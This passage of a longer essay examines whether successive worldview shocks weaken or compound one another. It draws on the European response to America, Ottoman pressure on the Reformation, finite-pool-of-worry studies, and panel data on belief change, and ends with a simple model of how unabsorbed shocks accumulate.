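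Elliott gave two main reasons. Educated Europeans relied so heavily on Greek and Roman authors that they had trouble seeing what those authors had missed. The Spaniards were also so successful at imposing their own religion and institutions that they had little need to learn from the people they ruled. The next generation praised Columbus for giving "to those strange lands the form of our own". Spain's last Muslim kingdom fell in the year Columbus sailed, and Linehan thought Elliott should also have looked at the country's long dealings with Islam, in which Christians had shown the same lack of curiosity.

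In *New Worlds, Ancient Texts* (1992), Anthony Grafton, a historian of scholarship, explained how old books made the discovery of America less shocking. Scholars around 1500 believed that the Bible, the church fathers and the ancients marked the limits of what people could know, and they learned mainly by commenting on these texts. Grafton argues that the texts, which America might have discredited, supplied a name, an ancestry and a place for what their authors had never heard of, and that "much of its sting was thus removed" (quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books).

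Each of these three steps has well-known examples. Spaniards who reported fighting women on a South American river in the 1540s called them Amazons, after the warriors of Greek legend, and the river is still called the Amazon. According to Genesis, everyone is descended from Noah, so scholars asked how his descendants could have reached America. Some proposed the lost tribes of Israel, and the Jesuit José de Acosta suggested in 1590 that the first Americans had crossed from Asia, largely by land. Others identified the new lands with Plato's Atlantis, or with Ophir, the source of King Solomon's gold.

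Columbus did much the same. *The Prolonged Discovery of America* points out that in 1498, at the mouth of the Orinoco, he spoke of "another world". But on his fourth voyage he was again looking for a passage through what he took to be the edge of Asia. By this account, Europeans discovered America only once they had the outline of a separate continent in mind, which took more than a century.

### The case for a faster effect

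Columbus's letter announcing his first voyage went through perhaps twenty editions by 1500, according to *The Age of Discovery*, so slow news does not explain the muted response. People read about the islands but kept most of their other beliefs.

Some readers did see that more was at stake. In 1517, the year of Luther's theses, Erasmus observed that if the ancient geographers were wrong to think there were only three continents, they might be wrong about other things too. This is an argument that shocks compound, because readers also relied on the same authorities for medicine, physics and much else, and even a small error gave them a reason to check the rest.

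The historian Arthur Slavin disputed Elliott's view in *First Images of America*, a collection of papers from a 1975 conference. According to a 1976 review in The New York Review of Books, he claimed that the discovery had an "immediate and revolutionary impact" on political thought. His main example is Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which describes an island without private property. More started from letters in which the explorer Amerigo Vespucci described peoples who held their goods in common. Other contributors traced American influences in Montaigne's essay on cannibals and in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*.

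*Utopia* shows that a clever reader could draw on accounts of America within a generation, but it is weaker evidence that America changed anyone's mind. More had plenty of complaints about England before he read Vespucci, and Plato and other ancient authors had already imagined communities that shared their property.

Elliott later admitted that measurement had been one of his greatest difficulties. Historians have no agreed standard for how quickly a society should respond to something wholly outside its experience, so "slow" and "muted" depend on what the historian expected. The 1976 review in The New York Review of Books goes further and argues that neither side can ever prove its case. Any changes were slight, they happened in many fields at once, and nobody can add them up. Much of the discussion of America was also spoken and left no record.

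The argument continued for decades. In *America in European Consciousness, 1493-1750*, the historian Karen Kupperman (1995) collected essays responding to Elliott and closed the volume with Elliott's own reflections. Natalie Zemon Davis, another historian of the period, concluded from the volume that, over several centuries, new knowledge both changed how Europeans thought and reinforced what they already believed.

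Another objection is that Elliott and Grafton looked too narrowly. The review of Grafton in The New York Review of Books complains that the book says little about people outside the print shop and the scholar's study. American silver helped drive up prices in Europe, and maize and potatoes eventually fed a great many people there. In the Caribbean, the Spaniards' arrival was a catastrophe for the inhabitants. The claim of a muted effect therefore applies to European ideas, and would be badly wrong if applied to the discovery as a whole.

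### Whether another shock muted America

Even if Elliott is right, a weak response to America counts as buffering only if another shock helped weaken it. Deference to the ancients and success in conquest could both have weakened the response even if Europe had faced no other shock.

There are two candidates for such a shock. One is the revival of ancient learning, which printing had recently made cheaper. It gave the people who had to make sense of America Plato's Atlantis and the ancient geographers, so one novelty made another easier to absorb. But the scholars who deferred to these texts had them in manuscript long before 1492, so it is hard to say how much difference the printed editions made.

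The other candidate is the religious split. Elliott noticed that Spaniards born before about 1510 wrote of the American peoples with more sympathy and insight than the clerics and officials who followed them. A meeting of Mexican clergy in 1532 stressed the Indians' spiritual capacity. The Mexican church council of 1555 called them feeble and inclined to vice, and the council of 1585 was even gloomier. In 1520 Charles V exhibited Aztec treasures in Brussels, and the artist Albrecht Dürer marvelled at them. Charles's son Philip II, influenced by the Counter-Reformation (the Catholic church's response to Protestantism), confiscated writings that recorded pre-conquest Mexican art.

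These examples, all from the 1976 review in The New York Review of Books, suggest that the struggle with Protestantism narrowed what Catholics were willing to learn from America. If so, one worldview shock weakened another, though partly through censorship. The examples also count against relying on generational replacement to bring acceptance, since here the younger generation was less receptive. But the same review offers a simpler explanation, which is that attitudes hardened as Europeans found out how much they could gain by exploiting the Indians. That motive would have existed without the Reformation.

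### Ottoman campaigns and European wars

The evidence for the second mechanism is more precise. The Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453 and Belgrade in 1521, destroyed the Hungarian army at Mohács in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529. Historians have long suspected that the Reformation survived partly because of the Ottomans. The economist Murat Iyigun (2008), in *Luther and Suleyman*, tested this idea with data on violent conflicts between 1401 and 1700.

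An earlier version, Iyigun's *Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism* (2006), sets out the reasoning as a model. Two neighbouring rulers can each spend money on an army and try to seize what the other has. The chance that the first ruler wins is

p₁ = β₁τ₁ / (β₁τ₁ + β₂τ₂)

where τ is a ruler's military spending and β is how effective that spending is. With only two rulers, neither can safely stop arming, because whoever does so may lose everything.

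A third ruler with a more effective army then appears on the border. If the first two fight each other, the winner must face the newcomer with fewer resources. Under some conditions, both now do better by not fighting each other, or even by fighting the newcomer together. Their agreement can last because either can punish a betrayal by joining forces with the newcomer.

To test whether real rulers behaved like this, Iyigun used political scientist Peter Brecke's catalogue of conflicts, which includes every known conflict with at least 32 deaths. For each period, he counted the conflicts among or within European states, the Ottomans' campaigns in Europe, and their wars elsewhere together with revolts inside their empire. He then used a regression to estimate how the number of European conflicts changed with the other two counts, after allowing for the long-term trend in warfare, population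 size and the number of recent conflicts. If the model is right, there should be fewer wars among Europeans when the Ottomans were campaigning in Europe, and more when they were fighting elsewhere or facing revolts.

The published results support the first prediction. At the turn of the sixteenth century, Ottoman conquests cut new conflicts among Europeans by roughly 25% and longer-running feuds by more than 15%. Each Ottoman engagement in Europe also shortened conflicts among Europeans by more than half. Between the 1520s and the 1650s, Protestant and Catholic forces fought each other less when the Ottomans were active in Europe.

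Reverse causation is a concern because sultans could choose when to attack. But a sensible sultan would attack while the Christians were busy fighting one another, which would make Ottoman campaigns coincide with more European wars. The true calming effect may therefore be larger than the estimate. The February 2006 draft also relates European wars to the previous year's Ottoman campaigns and reports a somewhat stronger effect.

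Rubin (2015), in a review of Iyigun's book on the subject, describes a later finding that Ottoman expansion into Europe was 70% lower when the sultan's mother was European, while campaigns in the east were unaffected. This gives some further reassurance that European quarrels alone did not set the timing of campaigns, since family ties at court may also have influenced it.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimated reduction in European wars between 1450 and 1600 was about 32% in the February draft, 45% in a revision that August (Iyigun, 2006) and 25% in the published version. The calming effect also appeared to weaken with distance from the Ottoman frontier in the February draft, but not in the August one.

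The evidence on religious wars is weaker than the evidence on wars in general. In the February draft, Catholics and Protestants fought fewer wars with each other when the Ottomans campaigned in Europe, as the model predicts, but the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the test. They also fought fewer when the Ottomans faced wars and revolts elsewhere, though they should have fought more, because a distracted sultan would have left them freer to fight each other.

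All these figures exclude wars with the Ottomans. In the February draft, each additional Ottoman campaign was associated with about half a conflict fewer among Europeans. Counting every conflict equally, a year with one more campaign therefore had about half a conflict more in total. The additive baseline is one more conflict, so this is buffering in the strict sense, but Europe as a whole was no more peaceful. Because the Ottomans fought in Europe in only about one year in three, the average reduction in wars among Europeans over the whole period is closer to a tenth than a third.

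### How the threat preserved the religious division

The Ottoman threat gave Lutheran sympathizers bargaining power as well as spreading fear. Ferdinand of Habsburg, who ruled Austria for his brother Charles V, needed German soldiers and money, and many of the princes and cities that could supply them had Lutheran sympathies. In the summer of 1526, with an Ottoman army approaching Hungary, the Diet (the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire) refused to discuss help until it had dealt with the religious question, and Ferdinand reluctantly gave way.

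When the Ottomans besieged Vienna three years later, Protestants joined the defence without asking for anything first. According to the historian Stephen Fischer-Galati, whom Iyigun quotes, they never did so again. They used later requests for help against the Turks to demand concessions on religion. Princes were still bargaining this way in 1604.

Charles V did not go to war with the Schmalkaldic League, an alliance of Protestant princes and cities, until 1546. He needed calm in Hungary to do it, and Sultan Suleiman wanted the same because he planned to march against Iran. By then Lutheranism was nearly thirty years old and had its own princes, pastors and schools. Charles won the war, but the Peace of Augsburg recognised the Lutherans in 1555.

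Rubin contrasts the Reformation with earlier heresies, which rulers had the resources to suppress. In the 1520s and 1530s, rulers needed those resources against the Ottomans. Rubin also reports Iyigun's observation that the Counter-Reformation really got under way only after 1571, when a Catholic fleet defeated the Ottoman navy at Lepanto.

So the Ottoman threat reduced fighting among Christians but also preserved the religious division that caused it. If Charles had been free to crush the Lutherans in 1530, there might have been one short, brutal war. Instead both churches had time to grow strong, and later generations fought the Thirty Years' War. Iyigun thinks the threat let Protestantism survive until its enemies could no longer destroy it, and that Europeans accepted religious pluralism only after some of the bloodiest wars in their history. He does not claim that the threat itself made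 Europeans more tolerant.

Whether the two shocks seem to weaken or compound each other may therefore depend on when one measures the effect, as it did in the seagrass model. A count of battles up to 1545 would suggest that the Ottoman threat and the Reformation weakened each other, while a count up to 1648 might suggest that they compounded. Nobody can know, though, how Germany would have fared without the Ottoman threat. Charles also had to fight the French and the Italian states, and Lutherans, if repressed, might have gone on rebelling for a century, as the Hussites' successors did in Bohemia.

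The threat did not unite everyone even while it lasted. Francis I of France made a treaty with Suleiman in 1535, because his main enemy was Charles V and the Ottomans were far from Paris. Catholics also used the Turks to discredit Protestants. *War and Peace*, an article on German politics after Lepanto, disputes the common claim that Protestant influence kept the Empire out of the league that won the battle. It traces the claim to Catholic writers of the time, who likened Lutherans to Ottoman Muslims. This bundling probably made the religious quarrel more bitter.

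### Attention and worry during Covid-19

The third mechanism is psychological. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about other threats when they worry more about one. The recession of 2008 seemed to support this, because doubts about climate change grew as people became anxious about money.

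Covid-19 allowed a much better test because it was a new and frightening threat that arrived suddenly, after researchers had already surveyed people about their other concerns. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown, for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*.

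Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People were slightly more convinced than before that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

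People talked about climate change less during the pandemic, though they thought it just as serious. Evensen and colleagues also examined nearly 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after March 2020.

The survey asked how serious people thought climate change was, but people can think a danger is serious without worrying much about it. School strikes over the climate and huge wildfires in Australia also took place between the two rounds, and could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events were close enough to people's lives to cancel out the effect of a pandemic. They suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

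In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked people directly about worry and measured attention separately, combining surveys from the United States, Italy and China with data from Twitter and the news. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried about it more, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. If anything, the two worries rose together, only partly because people thought the threats were related. The result is more telling because it goes against the hypothesis of Weber, who was one of the researchers.

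Not all the evidence agrees. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) used three standard word lists to measure daily emotion in tweets about climate change. When Covid-19 surged, these tweets expressed less fear and anxiety, even after allowing for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But the most anxious people may have been tweeting about the virus instead, in which case the calmer climate tweets would again reflect a shift in attention. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed and also cites findings that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts.

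On balance, there is a good case that people's attention is limited, but a poor one that their capacity for worry is. A limit on worry would protect people, because each new shock would push an old one out of mind. Limited attention leaves them as worried as before, but they read, argue and organise less about each shock. That may well weaken opposition to a new idea, but it also takes away some of the thinking by which a society would come to terms with it.

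Limited attention might help explain why America mattered so little to sixteenth-century Europeans. The Turks were closer and more frightening. According to Christianity Today's *From Crusades to Homeland Defense* (2002), pamphlets across Europe reported one Ottoman victory after another, and people as far away as England associated the word "Turk" with surprise attack. A historian could test the idea by checking whether printers published less about America in years when the news from the Ottoman wars in Hungary was bad.

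### Absorption or postponement

A muted response can mean that a society has absorbed a shock, or that the shock has yet to take effect. The two look alike at first, but a postponed shock later causes trouble that historians can trace back to the discovery.

America seems to have been a mixture of the two. Europeans absorbed the new geography. Mapmakers added a continent, theologians worked out how Noah's descendants could have reached it, and few people's faith suffered. But the ancients did eventually lose authority, as Erasmus had foreseen. Grafton himself writes that between 1550 and 1650 Western thinkers stopped believing that they could find every important truth in books. On this view, the ancient texts softened the shock only for a time, and using them to explain away a whole continent may have helped to weaken their authority.

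By the eighteenth century, the discovery of America was regarded as enormously important. According to the encyclopedia article *Enlightenment Thought*, the philosopher David Hume listed it with printing and the Reformation among the changes from which he dated "the commencement of modern History". Elliott regarded such judgements as exaggerated, and they are poor evidence of what people felt in 1550. America was also not the only influence undermining the authority of the ancients. Copernicus, the quarrel over the rule of faith and the revival of scepticism were doing so too, and no one has found a way to separate their effects.

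A delay may still be useful, because alternatives can develop in the meantime. Scholars who gave up on the ancients in 1640 could turn to other methods, such as the measurement and experiment that Mersenne and Gassendi recommended, and these had hardly existed in 1517. But delay also did harm. Spaniards who fitted the peoples of America into old ideas about pagans and barbarians were slow to learn anything from them, and many of those peoples died out in the meantime. In such cases a calm reception is closer to under-reaction, which could also happen with discoveries made by AI.

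The religious quarrel is a clearer case of postponement. Ottoman pressure settled none of the questions that divided Catholics and Protestants, and the worst fighting between them came after that pressure had eased.

### Whether a military threat is a worldview shock

The Ottoman advance easily passes two of the three tests for a worldview shock. It had reach, since villagers and princes alike feared it, and practical force, since people paid taxes, supplied soldiers and sometimes lost their homes because of it. Its depth is more doubtful, because Christians had been fighting Muslim powers for some eight hundred years and their view of the world already had a place for defeat by an infidel army. Luther and his followers at first took the Turks to be a punishment from God, an explanation as old as the Hebrew prophets. *Martin Luther, Islam, and the Ottoman Turks* describes how Luther at first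 stayed aloof from the question of what to do about the Turks, but became more involved as they moved up the Danube.

One can argue that the shock went deeper than this. The historian Diarmaid MacCulloch, whom Iyigun quotes, thinks the defeats showed western Christians that crusading as a whole had failed. People who had expected God to give them victory over Islam had to explain why he had not. But few of their other beliefs depended on that expectation, and most people blamed the defeats on the sins of Christians or on one another's heresies.

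The Ottoman threat was therefore closer to Covid-19 than to a worldview shock. Iyigun's study is good evidence that an emergency can weaken a conflict that a worldview shock has started, but much weaker evidence about two worldview shocks, because a threatening army gives enemies a reason to cooperate that a new continent or theory does not. The studies of worry have a similar limit. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, note that war and climate change differ in how immediate, tangible and personal they are, and a virus that might kill someone's parents next week will usually take precedence over slower dangers. Two unsettling ideas need not differ in this way. Evolution and the critical study of the Bible reached the British public within months of each other around 1860. They competed for the attention of the same clergymen and offer a fairer test.

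## The case that pace matters more than number

Several worldview shocks could put a society in serious trouble even if none made the others worse. If each takes decades to absorb and a new one arrives every few years, the unfinished adjustments pile up. On this view, the danger depends on how quickly shocks arrive compared with how quickly people can absorb them.

### Ogburn, Polanyi and Toffler

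The American sociologist William Ogburn first set out the idea systematically in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Tools and machines usually change first, and the laws, customs and beliefs that go with them catch up later. Ogburn called the delay cultural lag.

Ogburn's best-known example is industrial accidents. From about 1870, American factories and railways injured many workers, but an injured worker still had to sue the employer and prove negligence, a rule that had made more sense in small workshops with simple tools. States began to pass compensation laws only around 1910. Ogburn counted those forty years as lag, and injured workers and their families suffered most of the harm it caused.

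In a later article, *Cultural Lag as Theory* (1957), Ogburn explained how to establish that a lag exists. A researcher has to name two parts of a culture, show that they once fitted together, show with dates that one changed earlier or further than the other, and show that they now fit less well. He accepted that an idea could change before a technology. He also thought that lags accumulate when inventions come quickly, and that a war or revolution may then clear many at once.

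The dates in Ogburn's examples are easy to check, but whether two things "fit" is partly a value judgement. A mill owner in 1900 may have thought the old liability rules fitted modern industry very well. A long delay also doesn't prove that people were slow to learn. New York passed a compulsory compensation law in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down the next year. Part of the lag therefore came from people who understood the new situation but disagreed about what to do.

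The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the argument about speed most directly, in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He used the example of enclosure in England, in which landlords fenced off fields and commons, often to keep sheep, and villagers lost their living. The Tudor and early Stuart kings tried to stop it. Historians had tended to regard their laws as futile because enclosure eventually went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that slowing a change can do a great deal of good even if nobody can stop it, because "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". He thought what happened to the villagers depended on how fast they lost their old living compared with how fast they could find another.

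The history behind this is uncertain. Edwin Gay, an American economic historian, estimated in 1903 that enclosure between 1455 and 1607 affected less than 3% of the land in the counties he studied. The Crown's resistance may have worked, or there may have been little to resist. Polanyi's general point has better support. In *The China Shock* (2016), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and employment in the American districts most exposed to Chinese imports stayed low for at least a decade, although many economists had expected workers to move or find other jobs much sooner.

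In *Future Shock* (1970), the journalist Alvin Toffler extended the argument from institutions to individuals. He described the stress and disorientation that people suffer from "too much change in too short a time", and held that rapid change does harm whether or not the changes themselves are good.

Toffler relied on a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. It gave 100 points for the death of a spouse, 50 for getting married and 12 for Christmas, and people with higher totals fell ill more often. But the link was weak. Among some 2,500 sailors Rahe followed, the correlation between score and illness was about 0.12, so the score explained less than 2% of the differences in illness. Later researchers found that unwelcome events caused most of the harm and welcome ones caused little. Change in itself therefore doesn't seem to be what harms physical and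 mental health.

One of the trends Toffler described has also reversed. He emphasized how often Americans moved house, and around 1970 about a fifth of them did so each year. Now fewer than a tenth do.

Ogburn, Polanyi and Toffler all compared the speed of change with the slower speed at which people adapt, but they mostly had evidence about the first. None of them measured how quickly people change their beliefs.

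### How often adults change their minds for good

Repeated surveys of the same people make such a measurement possible. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of how a person answers a question. In the first, which they call active updating, people revise their last answer in light of what has happened since. In the second, settled dispositions, people form a view when they are young, and although events may push them away from it for a while, they drift back.

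The third interview can tell the two apart. Suppose someone says yes in 2008 and no in 2010. If she has really changed her mind, she will probably say no again in 2012, so the 2010 answer is the better guide. If she has a settled view and one of the two answers was a blip, both are equally good guides, and the best forecast is their average. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

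predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are overall. The important number is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if views are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more common.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been blips, about half of those people, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. The φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions.

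Kiley and Vaisey ran the test on 183 measures of attitude and behaviour. They found no sign of lasting change in 75 of them. For most of the others, less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the figure was never above 5%. Most views on race, gender and family seem to have settled before the age of 18. Age made a consistent difference for only 22 measures. Young people updated more on 14 of these and older people on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children.

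The method might miss a large worldview shock, because if the shock pushed everyone's answers the same way by the same amount, the whole change would appear in α and none of it in φ. Careless or misunderstood answers also pull φ towards 0.5 and hide some real changes. Small rates of change also add up. If a different 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, nearly a fifth would have done so after forty years.

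Researchers with longer-running data are less inclined to think that adults don't change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and allows for both lasting change after major life transitions and the lasting influence of early years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. According to a newer version of the same paper, the field now largely agrees that adults sometimes change a good deal, but that lasting change in most beliefs is uncommon.

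Generational replacement has large effects over long periods. Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* analyzed American survey data from 1972 to 2024 and found that average conservatism fell by 16.4 percentage points. Replacement accounted for 11.8 points and changed minds for 4.6. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compared many countries and found that most beliefs moved little even over four decades, and that replacement alone could account for a considerable part of the movement on many issues.

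If a society could revise a belief only as younger generations replaced older ones, it would do so very slowly. Adult life lasts about sixty years, so replacing half the adult population takes about thirty.

### Scientists and Planck's principle

Max Planck, who founded quantum theory, doubted that scientists change their beliefs faster than other people, even though revising beliefs is part of their job. He wrote that a new scientific truth does not win by converting its opponents, but "because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it. Historians call this Planck's principle.

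In *Planck's Principle* (1978), the philosopher of biology David Hull and his colleagues Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea that new theories win acceptance mainly because their older opponents die. They studied 67 British scientists who lived through the decade after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). By 1869 most had accepted that species evolve. Those who still rejected the idea were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Many scientists in middle age or later had changed their minds within ten years.

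Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) point out in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that tests on other theories have given Planck's claim little more support. They suggest that working scientists have too much to lose by ignoring a truly revolutionary theory once it has emerged. They looked for Planck's effect in ordinary research instead, where no single result forces scientists to respond.

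Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite American life scientists and identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly. The researchers mapped the small fields in which each scientist had worked, using the content of articles rather than citations or collaborations. They then compared these fields with similar ones whose leading scientist had not died.

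After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field and other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the paper. Most of the new leaders came from outside the field and drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their articles became highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the stars had used their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent. Outsiders entered less often where the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group or were in a position to limit others' access to money and publication.

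These results change how we should read Planck's principle, because the delay came more from outsiders who never tried to enter the field than from old scientists who could not change their minds. That reluctance depends on how a field is organised, which people can change much faster than they can replace a generation. But the study covers biomedicine, which has many small, specialised fields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to subjects such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

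### Americans and evolution since 1985

Biologists accepted evolution decades before most Americans did. They had long since settled the Victorian controversies over Darwin by 1985, when researchers began asking American adults whether human beings "developed from earlier species of animals". *Study: Evolution now accepted by majority of Americans* (2021), the University of Michigan's summary of this work by Jon Miller and colleagues, reports that Americans were evenly divided for more than twenty years. Acceptance then rose from 40% to 54% in roughly the decade to 2019, and first became the majority view in 2016.

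Education was the strongest predictor of accepting evolution, and the share of Americans with a college degree almost doubled between 1988 and 2018. Religious fundamentalism was the strongest predictor of rejecting it, but acceptance rose even in the most fundamentalist group, from 8% in 1988 to 32% in 2019. By then, 83% of liberal Democrats accepted evolution, compared with 34% of conservative Republicans.

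More recent polls give very different levels of acceptance, mainly because they offer different answers to choose from. In 2024, Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reported that 34% of Americans thought humans had evolved with God's guidance and 24% thought God had no part in it. Branch's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* reports that eight in ten people accepted evolution, guided or not, in a Pew Research Center survey of almost 37,000. The newest figures, in Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026), come from a June 2026 online poll of 1,012 American adults that did not offer guided evolution as a separate answer.

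| Poll | Year | Humans evolved | Humans have always had, or God gave them, their present form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by Branch | 2023–24 | 80% | 17% |
| Gallup | 2024 | 58% | 37% |
| Research Co. | 2026 | 47% | 39% |

Pew tested the effect of wording by giving two randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of the question. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey exposes Americans' complicated views on evolution and religion* (2019) reports that 18% rejected evolution when a single question included the option of God's involvement, and nearly a third did when Pew first asked whether humans had evolved and then asked how. So the rows in the table are not a trend, and the 2026 figure does not show that acceptance has fallen.

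Asking the same question each time is the best way to measure the trend. In Gallup's *Evolution, Creationism, Intelligent Design*, the share of Americans who think God created humans in their present form fell from 44% in 1982 to 37% in 2024, after peaking at 47% in the 1990s. The share who think humans evolved without God rose from 9% to 24% over the same period, with most of the increase after 2010.

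The age differences suggest that much of the change came from younger people replacing older people who died, rather than from people changing their minds. In Research Co. (2026), 63% of those aged 18 to 34 thought that humans had evolved, compared with 30% of those aged 55 and over. A single poll cannot rule out that people turn to creationism as they get older, but a study that followed the same people makes this unlikely.

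That study, described in the University of Michigan's *The evolving attitudes of Gen X toward evolution*, followed about 5,000 Americans born in the early 1970s from middle school to their late forties. People made up their minds as young adults, and most then kept their view. At school, a third had no view and 44% thought evolution only "probably" true or false. In the fifteen years after high school, 28% decided it was definitely true and 27% decided it was definitely false. Fifteen years later, the figures were similar, at 30% and 23%.

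Replacement still cannot explain the whole rise. About a sixth of American adults are new in any decade. If they are about 33 points more likely to accept evolution than the people who die, as the age gap in the 2026 poll suggests, replacement would raise acceptance by five or six points a decade. Miller and colleagues recorded a rise of 14 points. This calculation is rough and combines two different questions, but it suggests that a fair number of adults changed their answers, perhaps from "probably false" to "probably true", which would not show up in the figures for firm opinions.

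A society can also absorb an idea that many of its members reject. Americans who reject evolution live peaceably in a country whose laboratories and hospitals use a great deal of evolutionary biology. About a third of Americans in Gallup's series believe that God guided evolution, which fits the new idea into an older framework. But 51% of Americans in the 2026 poll wanted schools in their state to teach creationism, so the conflict is not fully settled after more than 160 years.

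### Same-sex marriage

The shift in attitudes to same-sex marriage is the main evidence that a whole population can change its mind quickly. In *Moving a Mountain* (2017), the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld compared 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had tracked for at least ten years. The average attitude moved 0.34 percentage points a year. Approval of same-sex marriage rose 1.76 points a year, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, the largest change of all. Attitudes to abortion barely moved over a longer period.

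Generational replacement cannot explain all of the rise in support for same-sex marriage, because support rose within every generation. The Society Pages reports that between 2003 and 2013 it rose from 17% to 31% among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. Kiley and Vaisey tested for lasting changes of mind and found them on all six questions about gay rights. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed substantially in the same years, but they attribute most of that change to replacement.

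Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, tried to find out why. They compared each of 1,378 Americans' answers in 2008, 2014 and 2016 only with that person's own earlier answers, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as upbringing or temperament. People who learned that a friend or relative was gay became over 20 percentage points more likely to support full marriage rights. People who started going to church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education also became more supportive.

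Old and young changed about equally, as did people in different regions and income groups. Together, these influences explained only about 30% of the change, or 4 of the 13 points. Lee and Mutz tested several other explanations, including President Obama's influence on Democrats and living in a state that had recently legalised same-sex marriage, and found no support for them.

This case is unusual partly because gay people were already present in most families and workplaces, so when they came out, others learned something new about a person they knew and often loved. Psychologists have found that contact reduces prejudice most when people get to know each other before they learn of the difference. Evolution offers nothing comparable, since people don't learn about it by discovering something new about someone they know.

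Political leaders also began to disagree in public about gay rights. Until Bill Clinton promised to support them in his first presidential campaign, leaders who mentioned the subject had almost always been hostile. Rosenfeld found that the share of Americans who thought gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77% in 1991 to 66% in 1993, around the time of that campaign. The timing suggests that the disagreement among leaders may have helped change public opinion, though many people were also coming out in those years.

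The issue was also constantly in the news. Kiley and Vaisey think this is why so many people were open to revising their views, and they add that public attention is limited, so only a few beliefs can change this fast at once. This makes the example of same-sex marriage less reassuring, because it suggests that a society can absorb one shock unusually quickly by concentrating on it but could not do the same for ten at once.

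Fast change may also be easier to undo. Gallup (2026) found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. By May 2026 it had fallen to 65%, according to The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*. Most of the drop was among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in Gallup's 2021 and 2022 polls to 37%. Some Republican supporters may have returned to their earlier view, and others may have switched parties. Kiley and Vaisey found that Americans change their party more readily than almost any other political attachment.

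The United States may be unusual here too. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* found that most of the change in attitudes to homosexuality across the countries it covers came from differences between generations.

### A model of the backlog

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not an estimate, shows how much can follow from pace alone. In the model, a shock of size 1 arrives every T years, and a society absorbs half of what remains of each shock every h years.

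1. After T years, when the next shock arrives, the part of the first that remains is 2^(−T/h). Call this r.
2. Just after the second shock, the backlog is 1 + r. Just after the third it is 1 + r + r².
3. If the shocks keep coming, the total approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − r), or 1/(1 − 2^(−T/h)).

Doctors use the same arithmetic to work out how much of a drug builds up in a patient who takes each dose before the previous one has cleared.

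| Years between shocks (T) | Years to absorb half (h) | Share left when the next arrives | Peak backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 25% | 1.3 shocks |
| 4 | 20 | 87% | 7.7 shocks |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 1.3 shocks |

In the first row, the society has dealt with most of each shock before the next one comes. In the second, shocks arrive ten times as often but people learn no faster, so the society always carries the equivalent of six or seven unabsorbed shocks, even just before a new one. In the third, absorption has sped up as much as arrival, so the backlog is the same as in the first. The backlog depends only on the ratio of T to h, so faster change is more worrying when shocks speed up more than absorption does.

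The spacing of shocks matters much more than their number. Ten shocks spread over four centuries never push the backlog above 1.3, but the same ten at four-year intervals push it to 5.8.

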